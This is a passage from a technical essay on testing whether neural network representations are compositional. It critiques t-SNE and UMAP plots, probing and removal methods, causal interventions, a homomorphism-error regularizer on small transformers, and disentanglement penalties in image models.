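We can bring any dataset as close as we like to a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart, by shrinking the distances and adding a constant. Bergam and colleagues conclude that every stationary t-SNE plot (one where the gradient is zero) can come from data that are almost equidistant. They started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different plots depending on the changes. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the same datasets.

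The conjunctive code is this equidistant case. To see how it responds to small changes, we can again add the A/B grouping to the additive code as a third coordinate of ±h. The four objects are then equidistant at h = 1. The last column below gives the best possible t-SNE plot at a perplexity of 2.9, which has a KL divergence of 0.

| h | Squared distance, one factor differs | Squared distance, both differ | Additive R² | Best t-SNE plot |
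|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | Square |
| 0.995 | 7.96 | 8 | 0.67 | The same square |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.67 | All four at one point |
| 1.005 | 8.04 | 8 | 0.66 | Two pairs: red square with blue circle, red circle with blue square |

The best plot is the same perfect square for every h below 1, even though a colour probe's accuracy on a held-out shape falls to near chance as h rises. Between h = 0.995 and h = 1.005, the plot changes to two separate pairs, although no squared distance changes by more than about 1%. (At h = 1, every σ gives a perplexity of 3, so none gives 2.9.) Real embeddings are never exactly equidistant, so the plot of a conjunctive code would depend on noise. Random vectors in a thousand dimensions have the same problem, because they are also nearly equidistant.

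### Added points and outliers

When the distances between points are nearly equal, adding one point can change the plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added a point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so t-SNE assigns it a large share of their affinity. In the conjunctive code, the mean is 0.87 from every object, and the objects are 1.41 apart. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

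Evaluators could make this mistake accidentally if they include the average embedding for each colour or for the whole dataset with the image embeddings when they run t-SNE. It is safer to run t-SNE on the image embeddings alone and then mark the averages of their plotted positions.

t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it tends to hide. Bergam and colleagues measured how far a point stands out by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). In a stationary t-SNE plot of many points, this ratio can't be much above 3.3, however extreme the outlier was, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP tended to put outliers even deeper inside clusters.

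A held-out combination, such as a red square, is likely to be an outlier because the network has never seen it. UMAP, like PCA, can add new points to an existing plot, but Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that this can create false structure. They fitted UMAP to a dataset of cells, then used it to place uniformly distributed random points, and these formed a pattern like that of the cells. A red square may therefore land in a sensible place on a UMAP plot even if it was far from the neighbouring points in the original space.

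### What the plots get right

Chari and Pachter argue against using these plots to explore data at all. Across several datasets, they compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, the fraction of cells in either list that are not in both, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. UMAP could also make groups of cells that were all close together look the same as groups that were all far apart. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and it preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

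Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it only measured distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead checked how often a cell's neighbours in the plot had the same type as the cell. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA plot. t-SNE and UMAP preserved between 15% and 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the other two preserved less than 5%. So the t-SNE and UMAP plots usually replaced a cell's nearest neighbours with other cells of the same type. Most of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

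t-SNE and UMAP also gave much higher silhouette scores than the original data. To Bergam and colleagues, this kind of difference is an exaggeration. Lause and colleagues think that the original distances may be the misleading ones, and both interpretations can be correct. Independent noise with variance v in each of D dimensions adds about 2Dv to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes such a constant. This is helpful if the constant is noise. In a test of compositionality, however, the constant could also come from a separate axis for every combination, and the plot can't show which it is.

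t-SNE also has mathematical guarantees. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) summarise one of them in *EmbedOR*, and know of no significant guarantee for UMAP. With suitable settings, t-SNE will show the clusters correctly if the distances within clusters are all similar and the distances between clusters are much larger. This doesn't guarantee that a clustered plot comes from well-clustered data. Also, 16 tight groups can satisfy the conditions whether their centres form an additive or a conjunctive code.

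Other methods can't avoid all of these problems. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treat a dataset as a graph that links neighbours, and ask how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours closer than some threshold r and everything else at least αr away. For almost all graphs on n points, the number grows at least in proportion to log n for any fixed α between 0 and 2, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, most graphs need at least about n/15 dimensions, or ten for 150 points. In a star graph, for example, a central point has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, and at most five of them fit around it in a two-dimensional plot. The conjunctive code with its mean added has this structure.

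"Almost all graphs" gives every possible graph equal weight, so in a typical graph each pair of points is linked at random with probability one half. Real embeddings usually have more structure, and some simple graphs, such as paths and cycles, are easy to plot. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every plot of a trained network is badly wrong. However, Snoeck and colleagues found similar limits for most graphs with planted clusters, so obvious clusters are not enough to avoid the problem. They note that this is consistent with the positive guarantees, because a plot can show the clusters correctly and still get the neighbours within them wrong.

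### A procedure for using them

As with the other tests, the evaluator should use a balanced set of images and fix the settings in advance. Chari and Pachter report that common choices of perplexity, or of UMAP's k, go up to about 10% of the number of points, and that different choices moved and merged their clusters. With 1,600 images, 100 per combination, a perplexity of 16 means that each image's neighbours mostly come from its own combination. At a perplexity of 160, they must include images from other combinations, so the plot is more likely to show whether the next-nearest images share its colour or its shape. Trying at least three values, with several seeds for each, will show which features of the plot are stable.

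For the main plot, it is best to start the points at their positions on the first two principal components, scaled down, so that the large-scale arrangement begins with some information about the data. Some of the final arrangement may be left over from this start, so the plot does not independently confirm the PCA plot. This initialisation also reduces the differences between seeds, so the runs that test stability should include random starts.

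Each plot also needs a measure of how well it preserves neighbours. Precision is the share of a point's neighbours in the plot that were also neighbours in the original space, and recall is the share of its original neighbours that are still neighbours in the plot. If an image's 20 nearest neighbours in the plot include six of its ten nearest in the original space, precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.6. Low precision means that many neighbours in the plot are false, and low recall means that the plot has separated many true ones. The two measures are equal if the same number of neighbours is counted in both spaces.

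van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, define another kind of precision and recall, which uses labels and doesn't need a plot. They take the graph of affinities that t-SNE or UMAP calculates before placing any points. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and its recall is the share of all points with that label to which it is linked. If colours don't form islands and precision for colour is also low, the problem is in the embeddings or the neighbourhood size. If precision and recall are both high, the placement of the points is to blame.

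For a grid of combinations, the evaluator can calculate the label precision using only links between different combinations. On the 4 × 4 grid, three of the 15 other combinations share a given combination's colour and three share its shape, so a conjunctive code scores about 0.2 for both factors. An additive code can reach 0.5 for both if its colour and shape steps are equally large, and can approach 1 for colour and 0 for shape if its colour steps are much larger. This is a better way to find the dominant factor than looking at the islands. It doesn't measure additivity, because giving each combination its own large extra axis would reduce the additive R² without changing which other combinations are nearest.

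Lause and colleagues still recommend these plots for forming hypotheses, but agree with Chari and Pachter that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. Any claim about the regularizer therefore needs a test on the full embeddings. If the islands group by colour, for example, the evaluator can compare the average distance between combinations that share a colour with the average distance between those that share a shape. If the islands seem to form a grid, the evaluator can use the additive R² and its leave-one-out version to test how closely each embedding matches the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

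## Testing whether the model uses the structure

The tests so far measure embeddings but not how the rest of the network uses them. A network could have a perfectly additive code for colour and shape at the regularized layer, while the layers above it respond only to shape. Colour would then be easy to decode but would have no effect on the output. Detecting this requires changing the embedding while the network is running and checking whether the output changes.

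### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can easily find a property that the task does not require. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make verb tense useless for this task, they kept only the training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 out of 393,000. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then froze all the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict a sentence's tense.

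For one architecture, the probe for tense was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after training in which tense never varied. Chance was 50%. When the probe tested whether subjects and objects were singular or plural, the two kinds of training also differed by less than one point. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings were initialized randomly instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it still hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training.

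In another experiment, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller embeddings. A colour probe could likewise succeed on a network that only needs to name shapes.

### Removing a factor

One way to test whether a network needs colour is to delete it. Let ŵ be the colour probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let h be an embedding measured from the mean. The evaluator replaces h with

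h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

then runs the remaining layers and scores the task again. Since any deletion can do damage, the same procedure has to be repeated with a random direction. In a thousand dimensions, most random directions contain very little of the variance, so a fair control also needs about as much variance as ŵ.

In the additive code, ŵ is (1, 0). Deleting it moves both squares to (0, 1) and both circles to (0, −1), which removes the colour but keeps the shape. In the conjunctive code, ŵ is (½, ½, −½, −½), and deleting it moves the red square to (¾, −¼, ¼, ¼). The red and blue objects now have the same average, so no linear probe can separate them. But all four objects are still at different points. The shape and the A/B grouping (red square and blue circle against the other two) both survive, so a later nonlinear layer could recover the colour from them.

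In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to output words. They fitted a linear probe to the last layer, deleted the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. This is called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to output, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

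| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

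Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy after deletion, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

Deletion can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The check is lenient because the extra input and retraining also improved the intact BERT by 3–4 points.

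The result for grammatical relations is the least convincing, because the method deleted 738 directions from BERT's embeddings, which have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and needed to delete 779 directions. Deleting random directions then left 4.7% accuracy, while deleting the directions the method chose left 8.7%. This was almost inevitable, since 779 random directions cover the whole space and deleting them leaves nothing for the output layer to use. Random deletion also lowered accuracy more than the method's deletion for the 45 parts of speech.

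Mean projection gave clearer results. For each class, it removes the direction between the average embedding of that class and the average of all the others. For grammatical relations, it removed only 41 directions and reduced word accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94.0%. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linear information about the property, gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller drops. Mean projection suits a balanced grid of coloured shapes because its directions are multiples of the additive part vectors. The directions for four colours span only three dimensions.

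Removing all linearly decodable information about a property from one layer may not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech this way from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below usual. The information may survive the removal in a nonlinear form, as colour does in the conjunctive code.

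### Refitting the probe after removal

Many researchers delete only one probe direction, which often removes almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* showed this on small networks of five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state as it processes input), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. The networks tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the combined effect of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets.

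After deleting the probe's direction, the paper trained a new probe on the altered embeddings. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For Mamba on odd and even, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

The paper explains this with a network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, deletion leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers also use the first coordinate, the task fails even though y is still present in the second. If they use the second, deletion has no effect on the task even though the network needs y. The paper concludes that neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needed the property, and recommends refitting the probe before interpreting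 either result.

The paper then used iterative nullspace projection to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the odd/even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten pairings of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions also greatly reduced accuracy, so the paper compared results at 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when the deleted directions were random.

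These larger deletions were also often incomplete. The LSTM lost 97% of its accuracy above chance on odd and even, but a new probe could still recover the answer 86% of the time. By the paper's argument, the LSTM's drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it needed the deleted information. In one Mamba run, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but did not reduce task performance. The network may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form.

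Standardizing the embeddings before fitting a probe can also make ŵ point along coordinates that barely vary, because converting the probe's weights back to the original space divides each one by that coordinate's standard deviation. In one pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction contained no more variance than a random one, so deleting it could show very little about whether the model uses the structure. The evaluator can check the variance along ŵ, or use mean projection on the original embeddings.

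### Replacing red with blue

Removal can show that a network needs colour, but the network might still represent red differently for every shape. Substitution tests whether the same change works everywhere. Using the additive part vectors, the evaluator calculates

h′ = h − u(red) + u(blue)

and passes h′ to the remaining layers. The output should change from red to blue, and nothing else about it should change.

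In the additive code, u(red) is (1, 0) and u(blue) is (−1, 0). Substituting u(blue) for u(red) moves the red square from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is the position of the blue square. The other three objects also move to the correct points.

In the conjunctive code, the best part vectors are (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) for red and the opposite for blue. The red square therefore becomes

(1, 0, 0, 0) − (½, ½, −½, −½) = (½, −½, ½, ½)

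This point is at distance 1 from the blue square, the red square and the blue circle, and is not one of the four valid points.

The output depends on the layers above. If the output layer has one unit for each object, which copies that object's coordinate, the red square, blue square and blue circle tie for first place. If it instead has separate linear outputs for colour and shape, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), the results are −1 for colour and 1 for shape. This means "blue square", so the conjunctive code passes. The same happens for all four objects, because adding a given vector always changes a linear output by the same amount. Substitution is therefore more informative at a layer with nonlinear layers above it. The evaluator should also measure how far h′ is from the embeddings of real blue squares.

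Another version copies the colour from a second image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the formula

h′ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h(target) + D A h(source)]

The invertible matrix A changes the coordinates so that some of them contain only colour, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. In the additive code, A can be the identity matrix, and D selects the first coordinate. Copying from a blue circle at (−1, −1) into a red square at (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), the blue square. As a control, the source can be a red circle, which should leave the output unchanged. Another control is to substitute part vectors fitted to shuffled labels and scaled to the same length. In every case the evaluator should score colour and shape separately, since a substitution that turns a red square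 into a blue circle changes the colour as intended but also changes the shape.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, tried a similar approach on a recurrent network that translated SCAN commands into actions. For each word in a command, they took the outer product of a vector for the word and a vector for its role in the command. They then approximated the command's embedding by a linear function of the sum of these products. When they replaced the whole embedding with this approximation, the network still produced the right actions for 94.83% of commands. The figure was 4.52% when the sum ignored the roles.

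Replacing the whole embedding shows that the approximation preserves the information that later layers use, but not that its parts are interchangeable. Soulos and colleagues therefore edited embeddings according to the structure they had found, and report that the output changed as predicted. They used SCAN's simple split between training and test commands, so the result does not cover harder kinds of new combinations.

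### Embeddings outside the normal range

An intervention can produce an embedding that no real input would produce, and the later layers may then behave unusually. Grant and colleagues prove that repeatedly copying coordinates between embeddings eventually takes us outside any region that is not a box aligned with the axes. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models moved embeddings away from their normal distribution.

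This is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore the difference, but it is misleading if the new embedding activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for normal inputs. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₃ + h₄ − 1) from the conjunctive code. It gives 0 for all four objects, but 0.5 for the substituted vector (½, −½, ½, ½). If this unit increases the output for "blue square", it breaks the three-way tie, and the substitution appears to succeed. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the difference between two class averages changes the decision for a similar reason.

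Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that rejecting embeddings too far from normal ones can fail as a safeguard. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

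They then measured how often an intervention that succeeded through a hidden pathway was further from the normal embeddings than one that succeeded without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. For pronoun choice, distances to nearby normal embeddings gave scores of 0.21–0.46, so the misleading interventions, which used the hidden pathway, tended to be closer.

A better test forced each later unit to stay within its range for normal inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When the pathway kept every unit within its range and made only the combination abnormal, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also used the combinations of activity seen in normal inputs did better on some models and tasks, but Liu and Chen consider this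 case unsolved.

The researchers planted these pathways themselves, so the experiment does not show how common they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one task, but only when the researchers excluded the genuine direction and searched for another that worked.

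Searching for directions that produce the desired output can find ones that work by pushing individual units out of range. In models where pathways of this kind had been planted, 81–100% of the search's successes on pronouns relied mainly on those pathways. For coloured shapes, it is safer to calculate the part vectors from the embeddings alone. The evaluator should still check the later units, because the example by Grant and colleagues used a simple difference between averages, not a search.

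### Interventions on held-out combinations

Substitution can also construct an embedding for a combination the network never saw in training. On the 4 × 4 grid, the network saw blue squares but never a red square. The evaluator can fit part vectors to the eight training combinations, calculate f(blue square) − u(blue) + u(red), and check whether the later layers output "red" and "square". Comparing that output with the output for a real image of a red square helps locate a failure.

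| | Constructed embedding works | Constructed embedding fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Real image works** | The later layers accept both, as they should if the network builds red squares from these parts | The network handles red squares in some other way |
| **Real image fails** | The later layers can handle a red square, but the earlier ones put the image in the wrong place | The later layers cannot handle the combination, or the part vectors are wrong |

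Grant and colleagues ran a related test on artificial embeddings of ten classes, arranged in a 2 × 5 grid. They learned the matrix A using some of the classes and tested it on others, where interventions produced the right output more than 99% of the time. The classifier had learned all ten classes, so this shows that the intervention generalized but doesn't show whether the classifier could handle new combinations. In a harder test, they learned A on one cluster of classes and applied it to another. A worked less well on the second cluster when interventions in the first had produced embeddings further from the normal ones.

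A model can pass an intervention test and still fail on new combinations. The conjunctive code with separate linear outputs for colour and shape passes every substitution if the outputs were trained on all four objects. If they were trained on only three, maximum-margin outputs get the fourth object's colour wrong, as in the leave-one-out test.

A network can also handle new combinations correctly without using the direction that the evaluator tests. Suppose that it stores colour twice, as in the (y, y) example, and has a separate axis for shape. If its output uses only the second copy of colour, it can handle every new combination correctly, but replacing red with blue in the first copy will not change the output.

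## Regularizers put to the test

We can apply these tests to two published attempts at regularization. The first, a recent penalty on small language models, lowered its own measure of compositional structure and improved accuracy on unfamiliar commands. The second, a family of older penalties on image models, often produced tidy representations that did not help with new combinations.

### Homomorphism error in small transformers

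An and Du trained transformers on artificial commands modelled on SCAN. Action words such as "jump" and "look" each produce one action, modifiers such as "twice" and "thrice" repeat it, and "then" joins two commands. "Jump thrice then look" should produce three jumps and a look. The main models had four layers, and they used five random seeds for every setting. To make learning harder, An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", into the training commands.

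In the main experiments, the training commands had at most two action words and the test commands had 5 to 12. The test therefore mostly measures whether a network can handle longer strings of familiar phrases, and doesn't measure whether it can apply "thrice" to a word it has only seen with "twice".

As a formula, a layer's homomorphism error is the average over phrases of

‖g(f(word), f(modifier)) − f(phrase)‖²

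where g is the learned operator. An and Du applied the penalty to layers 2 and 4.

They first used the error as a diagnostic, on networks trained without the penalty. Increasing the number of meaningless words from 0 to 15 raised the error from about 0.002 to 0.012 and lowered test accuracy from about 47% to 42%. They then averaged the error and accuracy over the seeds at each noise level and fitted curves to the averages. A quadratic and a cubic curve both had an R² of 0.73. This is also the main result of a workshop paper, An and Du (2026), *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*.

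If the fit included all 16 noise levels, a cubic would explain only about 20% of the variation in random data, so 0.73 is well above chance. But noise could raise the error and lower accuracy separately, and the two would then correlate even if neither affected the other. Comparing seeds at the same noise level would be more informative, but averaging over seeds removes that variation.

The other diagnostic experiments add little. Changing the number of layers from one to ten hardly affected either quantity. Networks trained only on commands with a single action word had a higher error (0.015–0.018, against 0.005–0.007 with more words) and were less accurate, but they had also never seen the word "then", which is enough to explain failure on long commands.

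Those networks still scored 35–47%, which is surprisingly high if accuracy is the share of output sequences predicted correctly, as the paper defines it. The scores may instead count individual correct actions, in which case the chance level could be high. Suppose that action words are equally likely to have no modifier, "twice" or "thrice". One word of each kind produces six actions in total, three of which repeat the one before. A network that always repeated the previous action would then be right about half the time, if it received the correct earlier actions at each step.

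Adding the penalty lowered the homomorphism error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and raised test accuracy (p = 0.023) in comparisons between networks with the same seeds and noise levels. The error for commands joined by "then", which the penalty did not target, also fell (p = 0.001).

### Two versions of the operator

The lower error is hard to interpret because the paper describes the operator in two ways. In both descriptions, the target for "jump twice" is the average ½h(jump) + ½h(twice), where h(jump) and h(twice) are the layer's activations at those words.

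The regularizer's equations give the operator both h(jump) and h(twice), so averaging them gives zero error for any network, as noted earlier. The two-layer operator used in training can learn this average if it has at least 128 hidden units, the size of the vectors. Once it has learned the average, the penalty no longer affects the network. Until then, the network can lower the penalty by making its activations smaller or less varied, as it could under many generic penalties.

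The paper's general definition instead gives each modifier its own operator, which receives only h(jump). This input supplies the first half of the target, so the remaining error is a quarter of the squared error in predicting h(twice) from h(jump). That error can't be zero for every network. In these transformers, each word's activations depend on the words before it but not on those after it, so h(twice) can vary with the action word and with any noise.

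If h(twice) is the same after every action word, the operator only has to halve its input and add a constant. Each phrase vector is then the sum of one part for the action and one for the modifier. But a network that only looked up a fixed vector for each word, without combining the words, would also pass the test.

The operator can also memorize, since a linear map on 128 dimensions can send four linearly independent vectors to any four targets, and the paper lists four action words as examples. The error would then come mostly from variation in context, such as a "foo" earlier in the command. A lower error would mean that the vector for "twice" is less sensitive to its surroundings. That could well help a network trained on noisy commands, but it is closer to robustness than to composition.

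| | Operator receives both words | Operator receives only the action word |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks can reach zero error? | All of them | Those where the action word's vector predicts the modifier's |
| What could lower the error? | A better-trained operator, or smaller activations | A modifier vector that varies less with context, or smaller activations |
| Useful check | Measure the error on a network with random weights | Fit the operator without one action word, then test it on that word |

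The text doesn't make clear which version An and Du used, although their released code should. They measured the error with linear, bilinear and two-layer operators and reported the average error. A bilinear operator needs two inputs, which suggests that the measurements used both words. It also can't compute the average of its inputs, because doubling both inputs quadruples its output instead of doubling it. Its error could therefore keep the reported average above zero even if the other two operators had no error.

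For commands joined by "then", the operator receives both parts in every version, and the target is again their average. Smaller activations would lower the error on these commands as well as the error on modifiers. The fall in error on these commands therefore doesn't show that better structure for modifiers spread to longer commands, as the paper suggests it did.

The diagnostic results have a similar problem. An and Du measured the error on phrases from the training commands, so networks trained on noisier commands were apparently also measured on noisier commands. Some of the rise from 0.002 to 0.012 could come from the commands alone. Measuring every network on the same clean commands would avoid this.

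### What the gain in accuracy supports

The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on how we interpret the operator. The penalty did not include the long test commands, and each regularized network was paired with an unregularized one that had the same seed and noise level. This is reasonable evidence that adding the penalty helps.

The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper plots the gains but does not give an average in percentage points. If the test used one pair of results per seed, a p-value of 0.023 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.8 times the average gain. For an average gain of 2 points, for instance, the interval would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points. With only five pairs, the result also relies on the t-test's assumption that the differences are roughly normally distributed.

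The reason for the gain is also uncertain, because the paper leaves out several of the controls described earlier.

| Control | Reported? | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Same seeds without the penalty | Yes | The effect of adding the penalty |
| Test commands outside the penalty | Yes | Evidence that doesn't depend on the error |
| Several values of λ | No | Whether accuracy rises steadily with the penalty |
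| Error divided by the variance of the activations | No | Whether the activations only shrank |
| Generic penalty, such as weight decay | No | Whether any restraint would do |
| Sham penalty | No | Whether the real pairs of words matter |

The sham penalty could pair "jump" with the activations for "twice" from an unrelated command. If the operator receives both vectors, it can average them as easily as it can for a real phrase, so the sham should improve accuracy about as much as the real penalty. If the operator receives only "jump", the real penalty should do better. These controls would be quick to run, since all the experiments together took about 30 minutes on one Apple M1 chip.

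An evaluator could also test the representation without the homomorphism error. Four action words and two modifiers make a grid of eight phrases, for which the chance level of the additive R² is 4/7, or 0.57. The activations are best taken at the last word of each phrase, because averaging over both words builds in some additivity. Training a network without "turn thrice" would test a new pairing directly. Replacing the part vector for "twice" with the one for "thrice" should then add one more action to the output.

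### Disentanglement penalties on image models

Researchers have penalised image models for longer, usually hoping for a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own coordinates. Changing an object's colour would then change only the colour coordinates. The additive code for four objects is disentangled in this sense. Most of these penalties apply to variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images without labels for the factors.

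The largest test of these penalties is *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Francesco Locatello and colleagues. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalties at six strengths, with 50 seeds on each of seven data sets. Stronger penalties generally lowered total correlation in the samples but raised it in the means, where it needed to fall. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means and kept them consistently low.

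Even independent means may not be disentangled. Suppose that one coordinate encodes size, another encodes position, and both follow the same normal distribution independently. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes size with position, but the joint distribution stays the same. A penalty that depends only on this distribution can't distinguish the two versions. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution with independent coordinates and a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the coordinates without changing the distribution.

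Locatello et al. (2019) conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless the model and the data favour the right solution in some other way. Their theorem doesn't apply to a penalty that uses factor labels, such as the additivity penalty on coloured shapes.

The rotation also shows how disentanglement differs from additivity. DCI, a common disentanglement score, fits a predictor for each factor, then measures how unevenly each coordinate's importance is divided between the factors. With two factors, a coordinate scores 1 if it matters for only one and 0 if it matters equally for both.

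| Code | Disentanglement score | Additive R² |
|---|---|---|
| Additive code | 1 | 1 |
| Additive code rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunctive code | 0 | 0.67 (chance) |

The conjunctive code scores 0 with the symmetrical probe weights used earlier. A low disentanglement score doesn't rule out a compositional representation, because the factors may have directions that don't line up with the coordinates.

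In the experiments, the choice of penalty explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The penalty and its strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed could score higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed, so a comparison based on a few runs could easily favour the wrong penalty.

Tuning the penalty on one data set did not help much on another. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting for one seed, then compared a model trained with that setting and a new seed to a randomly chosen model. The tuned model did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and score stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed and 54.9% when both changed.

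They also tested whether disentanglement reduces the need for labelled data by dividing a classifier's accuracy with 100 labels by its accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They caution that none of the methods reliably produced disentangled representations, so representations from better methods might still be useful. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores do not always rate the same representations as disentangled.

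### Disentanglement scores and unseen combinations

Locatello and colleagues trained their models on complete data sets, so they could not test new combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, held out combinations in three ways:

- One narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses in the bottom-right corner at certain angles. On dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges and left out one of the resulting 243 combinations.
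- Every image with a certain pair of values, such as squares on the right-hand side. The network still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- A whole range of one factor, such as every shape on the right-hand side. This tests extrapolation and not composition, because some of the parts are new.

They trained ordinary variational autoencoders and versions with two kinds of penalty, at two or three strengths each. They ran three seeds for each setting and reported results from the most disentangled run. This is a reasonable way to test whether high disentanglement is enough, but it provides little information about how a typical run would behave.

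All the models could reconstruct the narrow combination, whatever their disentanglement score, and all failed the other two tests. Success on the narrow combination is weak evidence of composition, because the training images included very similar ones. Leaving out all the squares on the right removes about a sixth of dSprites and makes it much harder for a model to succeed by relying on similar training images.

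When the networks failed, the less disentangled ones usually produced a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. A blob can have a low pixel error, so average reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether a network has combined the right parts. Scoring position and shape separately would have shown that the position was often right.

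Montero and colleagues then made the task depend on the factors. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| What was held out | Disentanglement score | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
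| Every image with a pair of values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
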